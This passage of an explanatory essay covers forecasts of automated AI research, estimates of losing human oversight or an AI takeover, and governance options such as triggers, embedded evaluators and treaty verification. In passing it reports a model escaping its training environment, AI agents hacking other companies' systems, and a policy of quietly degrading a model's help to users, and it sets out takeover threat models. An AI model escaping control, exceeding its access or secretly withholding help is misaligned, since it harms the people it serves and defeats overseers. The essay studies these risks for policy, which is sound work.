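A company could therefore withhold its best model, call that caution, and still race as fast as before. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a related objection in June 2026, in a thread that Willison quotes. Anthropic had just announced that its Claude Fable 5 model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it wanted to avoid accelerating the developers most willing to break its terms. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested, but it had always allowed itself to use its best model for the same kind of work.

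Howard proposed the reverse, that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, and that no company would gain a dangerous advantage. Although Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, he argued that a leading company that says it wants a slowdown should start by giving up its own use of its best model.

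Howard's rule would slow the frontier without stopping it. Suppose the top model makes research twice as fast, and the leader is 12 weeks ahead. The leader would keep improving at the ordinary pace with its staff and older models, while its rivals, working twice as fast, would catch up after 12 weeks. One of them would then take the lead and have to accept the same restriction. A bigger drawback is that the rule would give the strongest model to every other developer, including the most careless, so a leader that feared misuse would have good reason to refuse to share it.

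A developer could still delay its own use of a new model, as Anthropic does briefly with its 14-day wait. Amodei says the company has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use during further testing while staff strengthened monitoring and controls. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that outside evaluators, including METR, now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. An internal-only policy that included both a delay and outside access would give people some time to examine a model before it shaped the next one, and would let people outside the developer examine it too.

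## How likely do forecasters think each path is?

The time people have to examine each new model depends partly on how much of the research AI takes over. In June 2026, Anthropic described three ways this could develop and said which one it considered likely, but it gave no probabilities.

### Anthropic's three futures

In the first future, progress stalls as recent exponential trends flatten out, perhaps because good research judgement requires a new idea rather than more compute and data, or because chips or electricity run short. AI at about its mid-2026 level then spreads through the economy. People would have more time to adapt than in the other two futures, and could use it to get better at checking AI's work. They would still have a lot to check. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and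 fixing them became slower than finding them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it measures has levelled off yet.

In the second future, AI does most of the work of developing AI, but people still set research directions and judge the results. Anthropic believes it is probably heading toward this future. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. At the lower figure, each person would be responsible for the output of 100 researchers. People would keep their authority over the research, but their oversight could easily become nominal.

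In the third future, AI systems build their own successors, at a pace that depends on how much compute they have and how quickly they find ways to use it better. People's role is mostly to verify the systems' work. Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this future. Well-aligned models might discover safety methods that people have missed, or might be wise enough to halt development. Or today's occasional misbehaviour might become more common and harder to understand with each generation. Anthropic warns that people may be unable to build and verify the tools they would need to find out which was happening. People would then have no meaningful oversight, even if everyone at the company worked on it.

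The second future could turn into the third, so the length of the oversight period would depend largely on how long the second lasted. Some academics are sceptical of the third. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who says AI companies are jumping on a "hype train". It also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep progressing but sees no cause for concern.

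### When AI could take over the research

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write that account, estimates the likelihood of the third future. He sees a chance of 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will exist that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect this in 2026, and he thinks a smaller model may demonstrate it before a frontier model does.

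Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported Clark's forecast as a 60% chance of a model "fully training its successor" by then. That is a slightly different event, because a company might have a system capable of this but not let it go ahead, or might require a person to approve every stage. Clark's forecast could therefore come true while people still had meaningful oversight.

Clark's evidence comes mostly from public benchmarks, and it is stronger for engineering than for research. In one test, AI agents fine-tune small models to do well on a set of benchmarks. The best agents scored 25–28% in April 2026, while versions tuned by human teams scored 51%. Clark thinks AI cannot yet come up with radical new ideas, but he doubts it needs to, because he thinks most progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Someone who thought rare insights mattered more would give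 a lower figure.

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, all the authors predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything and able to automate all white-collar work.

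The group has revised its forecasts several times. Its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. By January 2026 the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the same takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

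METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it has been historically. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several other methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
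|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July–September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring because much of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's situation is unusual, or if METR misread it, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason. The last method also reuses the model that failed to predict the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it failed but reached no strong conclusion.

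Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks METR's report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace, and that some people are overreacting to it.

Forecasts also depend on which tasks people think AI research resembles. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's tests suggest when the results are easy to verify. Its author had expected a factor of about four, and now expects faster progress. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, however, models manage tasks only a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. A model with a 12-hour time horizon on those tests would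 therefore have a time horizon of about 240 hours on easily verified software tasks and four to six hours on typical company tasks.

### From automated research to superintelligence

The interval between AI taking over the research and superintelligence is the part of the forecast that matters most for oversight. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software explosion happens. Their own forecast implies a similar or shorter interval. If the superhuman researcher arrived in July 2027 and AI outperformed experts at virtually everything before 2028, at most six months would separate the two. (Greenblatt's suggestion that a system might become very superhuman in under a month describes a possibility that worries him, and he did not offer it as a central estimate.)

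The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had made very fast takeoffs less likely by accounting for the time it takes to train each new model. Brendan Halstead went further, allowing a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make going from automated coding to AI that beats experts take at least six months. The update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out government intervention, for example, so anyone who expects a substantial slowdown should expect later dates.

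Forecasters disagree most about whether an explosion will happen at all. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast from late November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that a software explosion would produce roughly ten years of progress in six months at some point in the next three years. Kokotajlo, also on the podcast, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

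For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam video game store and can control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, that will be only moderate evidence against Kokotajlo's view, because he thinks automated research is just slightly more likely than not in that year and might take until 2028 or 2029.

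Broad surveys of researchers are out of date. The latest large one available to Sarma and colleagues in early 2026 was the 2023 survey, which gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. That was 13 years earlier than the median in the previous year's survey. Framing the question differently, without changing the definition, can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Respondents in 2023 had not seen AI agents do research, so the survey is now more useful as a record of what researchers expected then than as a forecast.

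The most recent views on takeoff speed come from a few individuals, who may not be typical. People who think an intelligence explosion very unlikely have little reason to publish quarterly updates. Sarma and colleagues found that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Forecasts of lost control

Almost all these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, or how soon. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they discuss timelines:

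- AI gains a particular capability.
- AI has some effect on the physical world.
- Human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
- AI takes over AI research and people are, in practice, out of the loop.
- AI is visibly in charge.
- Everyone is dead.

Loss of oversight is closest to the fourth event, which could happen well before the third. People who had lost track of the research might still be able to shut it down and start again. Mowshowitz thinks it is realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027. Clark also discusses the danger but gives no probability.

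Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has estimated the risk of a related event, an AI takeover. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), published on November 16, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

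Christiano puts the three-year risk of an AI takeover near 50% if AI laboratories take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) also gives 50%, but for a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can. A disaster could include outcomes other than a takeover.

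The chance of losing oversight must be at least as high as the chance of a takeover, because a takeover requires lost oversight and also systems that can seize power and act to do so. If a takeover within the year required superintelligence, Christiano's two figures would imply a takeover in about 30% of the cases with superintelligence (10% divided by 33%). The figure for a race at full speed would be higher, because his 10% allows for some slowing. He also thinks it "quite likely" that at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, people would become unable to control the systems they were producing.

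### Estimating the chance of losing oversight

A rough estimate of the chance that a fast takeoff ends oversight needs four probabilities: that AI research becomes fully automated within some period, say three years; that progress then accelerates sharply; that developers don't stop; and that oversight fails to keep up. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The inputs in this table are invented and only show how the arithmetic works.

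| Step | Lower input | Higher input | Total if only this step changes from lower to higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research is fully automated | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Progress accelerates sharply | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Developers do not stop | 0.4 | 0.7 | About 9% |
| Oversight fails to keep up | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% |
| All four multiplied together | 5% | About 24% | |

None of the individual disagreements is large, but together they make the higher total almost five times the lower one. With these inputs, the biggest disagreement is over whether developers stop. Most published forecasts leave this step out by assuming no slowdown. Someone who uses the AI Futures Project's dates unadjusted is in effect assuming a probability of 1 that developers don't stop.

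Forecasters disagree about the first two steps by more than the range used here. The combined probability of those steps is 25% with the lower inputs and 56% with the higher ones, while Erdil gives 10–20% and Kokotajlo more than 50% for roughly the same outcome. If we use 15% for Erdil and 55% for Kokotajlo, with the higher inputs for the last two steps in both cases, the totals are about 6% and 23%. Two people who agree completely about companies and oversight could therefore still reach totals that differ almost fourfold.

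The range for the last step could be even wider. Someone who trusted AI-assisted oversight might put the chance of failure at 0.1, and someone who thought no person could follow a superhuman researcher might put it at 0.95. With the lower inputs for the other steps, the total would range from 1% to 9.5%. Experiments on supervising stronger systems have not yet shown which estimate is closer.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the sources of such disagreements by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. In one comparison, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the current state of the technology and agreed that human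 extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast capabilities would arrive, which affects the first two steps, and about whether people could recover from a failure, which affects how much a lapse in oversight would matter.

New evidence could narrow disagreements like these, but the step about developers depends on decisions that people have not yet made, and a frightening forecast might change those decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that show how the odds change under different policies, since a government cannot tell from a 20% forecast alone whether a particular action would help. In the table, an agreement that halved the chance of developers carrying on, from 0.7 to 0.35, would also halve the higher total, from 24% to 12%.

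### A chain that ends in catastrophe

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* sets out a longer chain, for a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe quickly. It gives six conditions:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either already knows enough to cause a catastrophe or lacks some of the knowledge.
3. If it lacks knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
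4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control, meaning the actions it can take with its permissions, tools and access.
5. Its knowledge and control together are enough for a catastrophe.
6. It misuses this ability quickly.

"Quickly" here means in anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks. Only one of the second and third conditions needs to hold, because a system that already knows enough doesn't need to learn more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance it knows enough at the start and a 20% chance that it learns quickly if it doesn't. The chance that it has the knowledge in time is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%.

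According to the paper, the third condition is weakest when the missing knowledge is physical, because experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is. In its simulations, a system that always picked the best available idea needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field, where each test took 100 units, and 9.4 units in a digital field, where each test took one. A catastrophe could still come quickly if it were purely digital, or if a dangerous system already existed behind a weak barrier.

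This chain of six conditions begins with superintelligence, while the four-step estimate is partly about whether AI gets that far. The chain also ends in a catastrophe rather than in lost oversight, so someone could think the six conditions very unlikely to hold together and still expect people to lose oversight. For example, a system might need two years of experiments before it could do catastrophic harm, and people might not understand what it was doing at any point during them.

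### Why multiplying steps can understate the risk

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain tends to give a smaller number the more steps there are, even if every step is likely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each come to only 11%. This calculation is misleading if the steps tend to happen together. For example, if research judgement turns out to be easy to automate, AI will probably take over the research sooner, progress will probably accelerate more, and reviewers will have less time.

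Suppose the four steps either all have a 90% probability or all have a 20% probability, and the two cases are equally likely. The probability that all four steps happen is then the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is about 33%. Averaging first, to get 55% for each step, and then multiplying the four averages gives about 9%, which is too low.

The remedy is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened, but this requires people to take seriously a world in which something they didn't expect has happened. The AI Futures Project had given the speed-up at Anthropic a less than 4% chance in August. After METR reported the speed-up, the project changed its forecasts for all the later steps.

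A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries* presents its six conditions as sufficient but not necessary for a fast catastrophe, and cites earlier work by Barrett and Baum and by Sotala that mapped several routes. Oversight could fail without a sharp acceleration, as in Anthropic's second future, if people approved more and more work they could not follow. The lower inputs in the table give a 25% chance that AI research is automated without progress speeding up sharply. If oversight failed in a fifth of those cases, the total would double from 5% to 10%. Developers might also stop and then resume too early, or lose track of the research before AI had fully automated it.

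Links between the steps can also lower the risk. A sharp acceleration might lead to alarming incidents that make developers more willing to stop, as OpenAI did when a model escaped its training environment in September. If this lowered the chance of developers carrying on from 0.7 to 0.3, the higher estimate would drop from 24% to about 10%.

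## What can governance do if the oversight period is short or absent?

Governments can decide when a developer must stop before an alarming incident occurs. The rules they need depend on how human oversight might be lost. If AI went from human-level to superhuman with no interval, only rules already in force would help. If the interval were short, safeguards would have to start automatically, because nobody would have time to debate them. If oversight continued formally but not in practice, outsiders would need ways to find out. If a developer wanted to hand over control to AI, somebody would need the right to approve or forbid it.

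In September 2026, Chan and colleagues gave policymakers three priorities: finding out how far companies have automated AI R&D, developing ways to pace and constrain that automation, and preparing society for its effects. They expect an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was and did not settle on strong recommendations, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparation should start now.

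### If there is no interval: rules already in force

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 dates from September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers of such models must register with the state and publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced an enforcement team in November.

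None of these laws would stop a company from automating its research. They mainly require it to assess risks and report on them, and many of these duties apply only when it releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what happens when a company uses a model only internally. The California and New York laws both require a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to review its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

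Neither law defines extensive use. A company could let ten researchers try a new model, then add a few teams each week until the model was running most of its experiments, without ever clearly being required to carry out the review.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covered if "extensive", which the law does not define | The same, for models with some connection to New York | Probably covered, but lawyers dispute the research exemption |
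| Routine reports on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | Mainly a high-level safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Report even if the model was never released |

Regulators would learn little from these reports. The states receive summaries rather than test data, and Kwon and Casper found no way for regulators to check a company's claims independently. The company also decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Weeks of daily fine-tuning could produce a much stronger system without any single change seeming large enough to report.

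The definitions of a reportable incident are narrow too. New York's includes loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Incident reports that companies file with New York are exempt from the state's public records law.

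Congress is considering bills that would go further. According to IFP, the FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the federal government on risks from internal use, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can automate AI research or materially speed it up. Meanwhile, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* warns that federal policy may override some state laws.

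Some preparations would help whether or not anyone foresaw the shift to superhuman AI. Chan and colleagues recommend better medical countermeasures, emergency plans for a loss of control, and legal safeguards on how governments use AI. Many of these take years to set up, so a government that waited for proof of superhuman AI would start too late.

### The EU's disputed research exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers, and the incidents of summer 2026 are their first test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. EU officials wanted to know about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. As of December 6, the European Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU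 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that has never been released outside the company. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its "own use". But it excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into service, as well as systems developed and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four arguments that internal deployment is covered, and the objections based on these exclusions.

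Kwon and Casper read the exclusions narrowly. They think using a model to speed up commercial AI development is product research, so the scientific exemption should not apply. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the research exemption covers testing, which is when both companies' incidents happened. Stanciuc repeats an account from people familiar with the matter, who say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

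An escape during testing might fall outside the Act if the company had not yet put the model to work. But if the model had already been writing training code for its successor, the company would find it much harder to claim that the test came before the model went into service.

Toner and colleagues note that the Act may not cover internal deployment outside the EU, which would be a very large gap because the leading developers are American.

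### If the interval is short: automatic triggers

If AI research ran at ten times today's pace, each quarterly summary would cover progress that now takes two and a half years. A company that took the full 72 hours to report an incident would make what is now a month's progress in that time. Legislators would therefore have to agree beforehand on what to measure, what level is too high, what happens when a company reaches it, and who decides when work can resume.

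Chan and colleagues suggest that a trigger could lead a government to require better monitoring before automated research continues, or to limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. The government could also arrange with data centre operators to pause particular AI research workloads without shutting down everything else.

Suppose the limit were two years' worth of progress, at today's pace, in any calendar year. A company working ten times as fast as today would reach it in about ten weeks. It could spend the other 42 weeks serving customers, testing its models or improving its monitoring. IFP similarly proposes that once automated research passes a threshold for severe risk, the government should encourage companies to move staff and chips to applications and safety. AI could still advance much faster than it does now.

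Anthropic's own safety policy already has a trigger, a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. Either an observed or an expected speed-up counts. This makes sense if the oversight period may be short, since a company that waits for proof could lose much of its time to respond. But Anthropic wrote the threshold and judged when it had met it. A law could assign the measurement to someone with less at stake.

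Even outsiders find it hard to measure the pace of research. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, while Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities as of August, according to IFP. A trigger set at twice the earlier pace would have been met under some of these measures but not others.

The best evidence may also arrive last. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks from engineering, through experiments and ideas, to strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and they warn that signs of progress on these may not appear until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how quickly AI advances through the lower levels. A trigger based on those levels would sometimes give false alarms, so its first response should delay progress only slightly. A two-week review after a false alarm would delay progress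 by two weeks, whereas missing a real tenfold acceleration for a month would allow ten months' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, to happen without review.

### If oversight is nominal: outside tests

If a company's reviewers approve work they can't understand, its paperwork will still be complete, so a regulator who only reads reports will probably miss the problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before companies deploy them internally, or to work inside the companies. The US already does this with nuclear power plants, where government inspectors are permanently on site, and with banks.

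Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do this voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

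These limits matter because a company may have honest commercial reasons to remove the evidence that outsiders need. Anthropic, for example, said the evidence it redacted from METR's report could help other developers move faster. One solution would be to let a government body read the full report and let the evaluator say publicly whether the redactions changed its conclusions.

Evaluators inside a company could also test its oversight. They could plant flaws in AI-written code and count how many the reviewers catch. They could ask staff without warning to stop a running job, and time how long it takes. Or they could ask the executive who approved a training run to explain its main risks without help from an AI system. The results would be scores that reveal no trade secrets, so the company would have little reason to redact them.

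Experts disagree about how much of this to put into law. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reporting requirements. IFP would require companies to disclose how they manage risk but leave the sharing of scientific information voluntary. At the CSET workshop, some people with government experience praised the information sharing that companies already do informally with agencies. A strict legal duty could let company lawyers decide what gets shared, and it might require measurements that are no longer useful. But a company that shares informally can stop when the news is bad.

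Employees may be the first to know that reviews have become a formality. California's law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. An ordinary engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them might not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

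### If a handoff is chosen: who may authorise it

The state laws come closest to regulating a handoff when they require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model extensively. But the company does the review and makes the decision itself, and the laws do not require anyone else's consent.

A law on handoffs would need to define when one happens, which is difficult if AI takes over gradually. It could require approval for specific actions instead of setting a date. For instance, an AI system might need outside approval before it could start a frontier training run, change the monitoring of other AI systems or choose its successor without a human decision. In an iterated handoff, the law would also have to specify whether approval of the first system covers the later ones. If it does, the approvers are accepting systems that do not exist yet. Otherwise, each generation needs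 a new human decision, so the handoff is only partial.

It also matters who approves a handoff. An executive might authorise one to beat a rival, or a head of government might do so to gain power. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. A law could require separate approvals from the company's board, a regulator and a legislative committee, so that no one person could order a handoff. But if all three relied on the same AI-written safety report, a mistake in it could mislead them all.

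IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a large shift of resources away from automated AI research. The argument seems even stronger for a handoff, which people may be unable to reverse. IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to set guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs. No US agency could make an informed decision about a handoff today, because the government lacks the staff and access to follow the research closely.

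### A ban, a treaty or a ten-year delay

The strongest proposals would prevent superintelligence until people are ready to oversee it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

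A ban would work even without an oversight period, provided that it took effect in time and defined the right systems. Defining them is the hard part, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. If the list of precursor traits is too short, a company could legally build something dangerous, and if it is too long, the law would cover ordinary products. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would also need a careful definition because Claude already writes most of the code at Anthropic, the company that develops it.

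An American ban would not bind developers elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the US and China lead an agreement to halt dangerous AI development until it can be done safely. The institute acknowledges that this would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information during inspections, but argues that racing would be worse.

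The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a slower path rather than an indefinite halt. In its scenario, Plan A, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the central claim is that governance has to become a treaty about compute instead of voluntary promises by companies.

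Ten years would allow several rounds of legislation and much longer tests of oversight methods than any company plans now, but it would not necessarily keep people in charge at the end. In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors says that by the time of the plan's epilogue, people should in practice mostly be handing over to AI systems, but concedes that making those systems philosophically competent enough may be very difficult.

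Critics doubt that the agreement would hold. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's use of compute but has no real procedures for making decisions. If inspectors found that AI was improving faster than expected, and only one of the two countries wanted to slow down, accurate measurements would not settle the dispute.

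Friedman makes a related objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken an agreement, but cannot give it a reason to stay in one as its leaders, technology and relative power change. But countries often refuse to sign arms control agreements they cannot verify, so verification may be necessary for a lasting agreement even though it is not enough.

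### What verification has to detect

An inspector checking an agreement on AI has to verify four things: that a country has truthfully described the large computing jobs it declares, that those jobs follow the rules, that its declared data centres are not running secret jobs, and that it has no secret data centres.

Declared jobs are the easiest to check. For example, an inspector can rerun a small random sample and compare the results with what the operator reported. If 1% of jobs break the rules and the inspector can recognise a violation, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. IFP describes other methods, such as measuring a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work it is doing, or having a trusted AI system inspect confidential data, report only whether there was a violation, and then wipe its memory.

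Automated AI research is harder to recognise than a large training run. Much of it consists of running existing models, as data centres also do to serve customers. A million agents looking for better training methods might use the same chips in much the same way as a million agents writing software for banks. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know what the agents were working on, which companies and governments would be reluctant to reveal.

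Better software also weakens any fixed limit on computing. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ operations can produce a model that used to take 10²⁷. An agreement would have to lower its limits as methods improve, including methods that a country has kept secret.

Inspecting declared sites will not reveal secret data centres. IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for them with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. The danger from a hidden site depends partly on how much computing power everyone else has. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be small beside ten million chips working openly, but if other countries had dismantled their AI clusters, it could be the world's most powerful AI project.

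*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that countries could begin physical inspections immediately if they gave inspectors access to data centres. More discreet methods need new technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that with serious effort, countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years. One scheme would install special hardware in the data centres and build a shared facility, trusted by both sides, to check sensitive data without revealing it.

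A few years may be too long, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI could probably take over AI research in 2027. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, and that no method is mature. It proposes a competition in which teams run small computing clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. It warns that without better methods, "pacing" could come to mean pausing, because countries could verify only that the machines were off.

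### Abuse, unequal caution and delayed benefits

A government with the power to halt AI research could misuse it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets a government slow down every company except its favourite. Misuse would be harder if the regulator published its thresholds in advance and applied them to every company, if courts could review each order, and if orders expired after a few weeks unless the regulator produced evidence to renew them. Court review would be less effective if the oversight period were very short, because a court that took six months to decide would be too late to correct either a wrongful halt or a wrongful refusal to order one.

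Doing nothing also leaves a great deal of power with a few people. IFP worries that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else, giving the company an advantage in hacking or persuasion. A halt might protect the public from this, as long as the government did not take the models for itself.

Rules can also penalise the most careful developers. If a trigger depends on companies' own measurements, the company that looks hardest for danger will probably find it first and have to stop, while a careless rival carries on. Legislators could prevent this by having the same outside evaluators apply the same tests to every company above a certain size.

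Foreign rivals are a harder problem. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly available models trail the frontier by about eight months, so American companies could lose their lead if they alone paused for longer. It recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to lengthen the lead, and working with China on ways to verify an agreement. These measures could conflict, because China may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold back its industry.

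Delay would also do harm. Advanced AI might speed up the search for new medicines, and people could die waiting for them. Suppose a one-year delay led to a million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 8,000. Whether it would do so depends on how people used the time. If companies kept improving their methods in secret and nobody got better at overseeing the results, people would still die because of the delay, and the danger would fall very little.

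A pause limited to automated AI research would block fewer of AI's benefits than a ban on new data centres, because companies could still use existing models to develop medicines. IFP thinks governments should work out such limits now, since frightened politicians might otherwise impose much cruder ones after a disaster.
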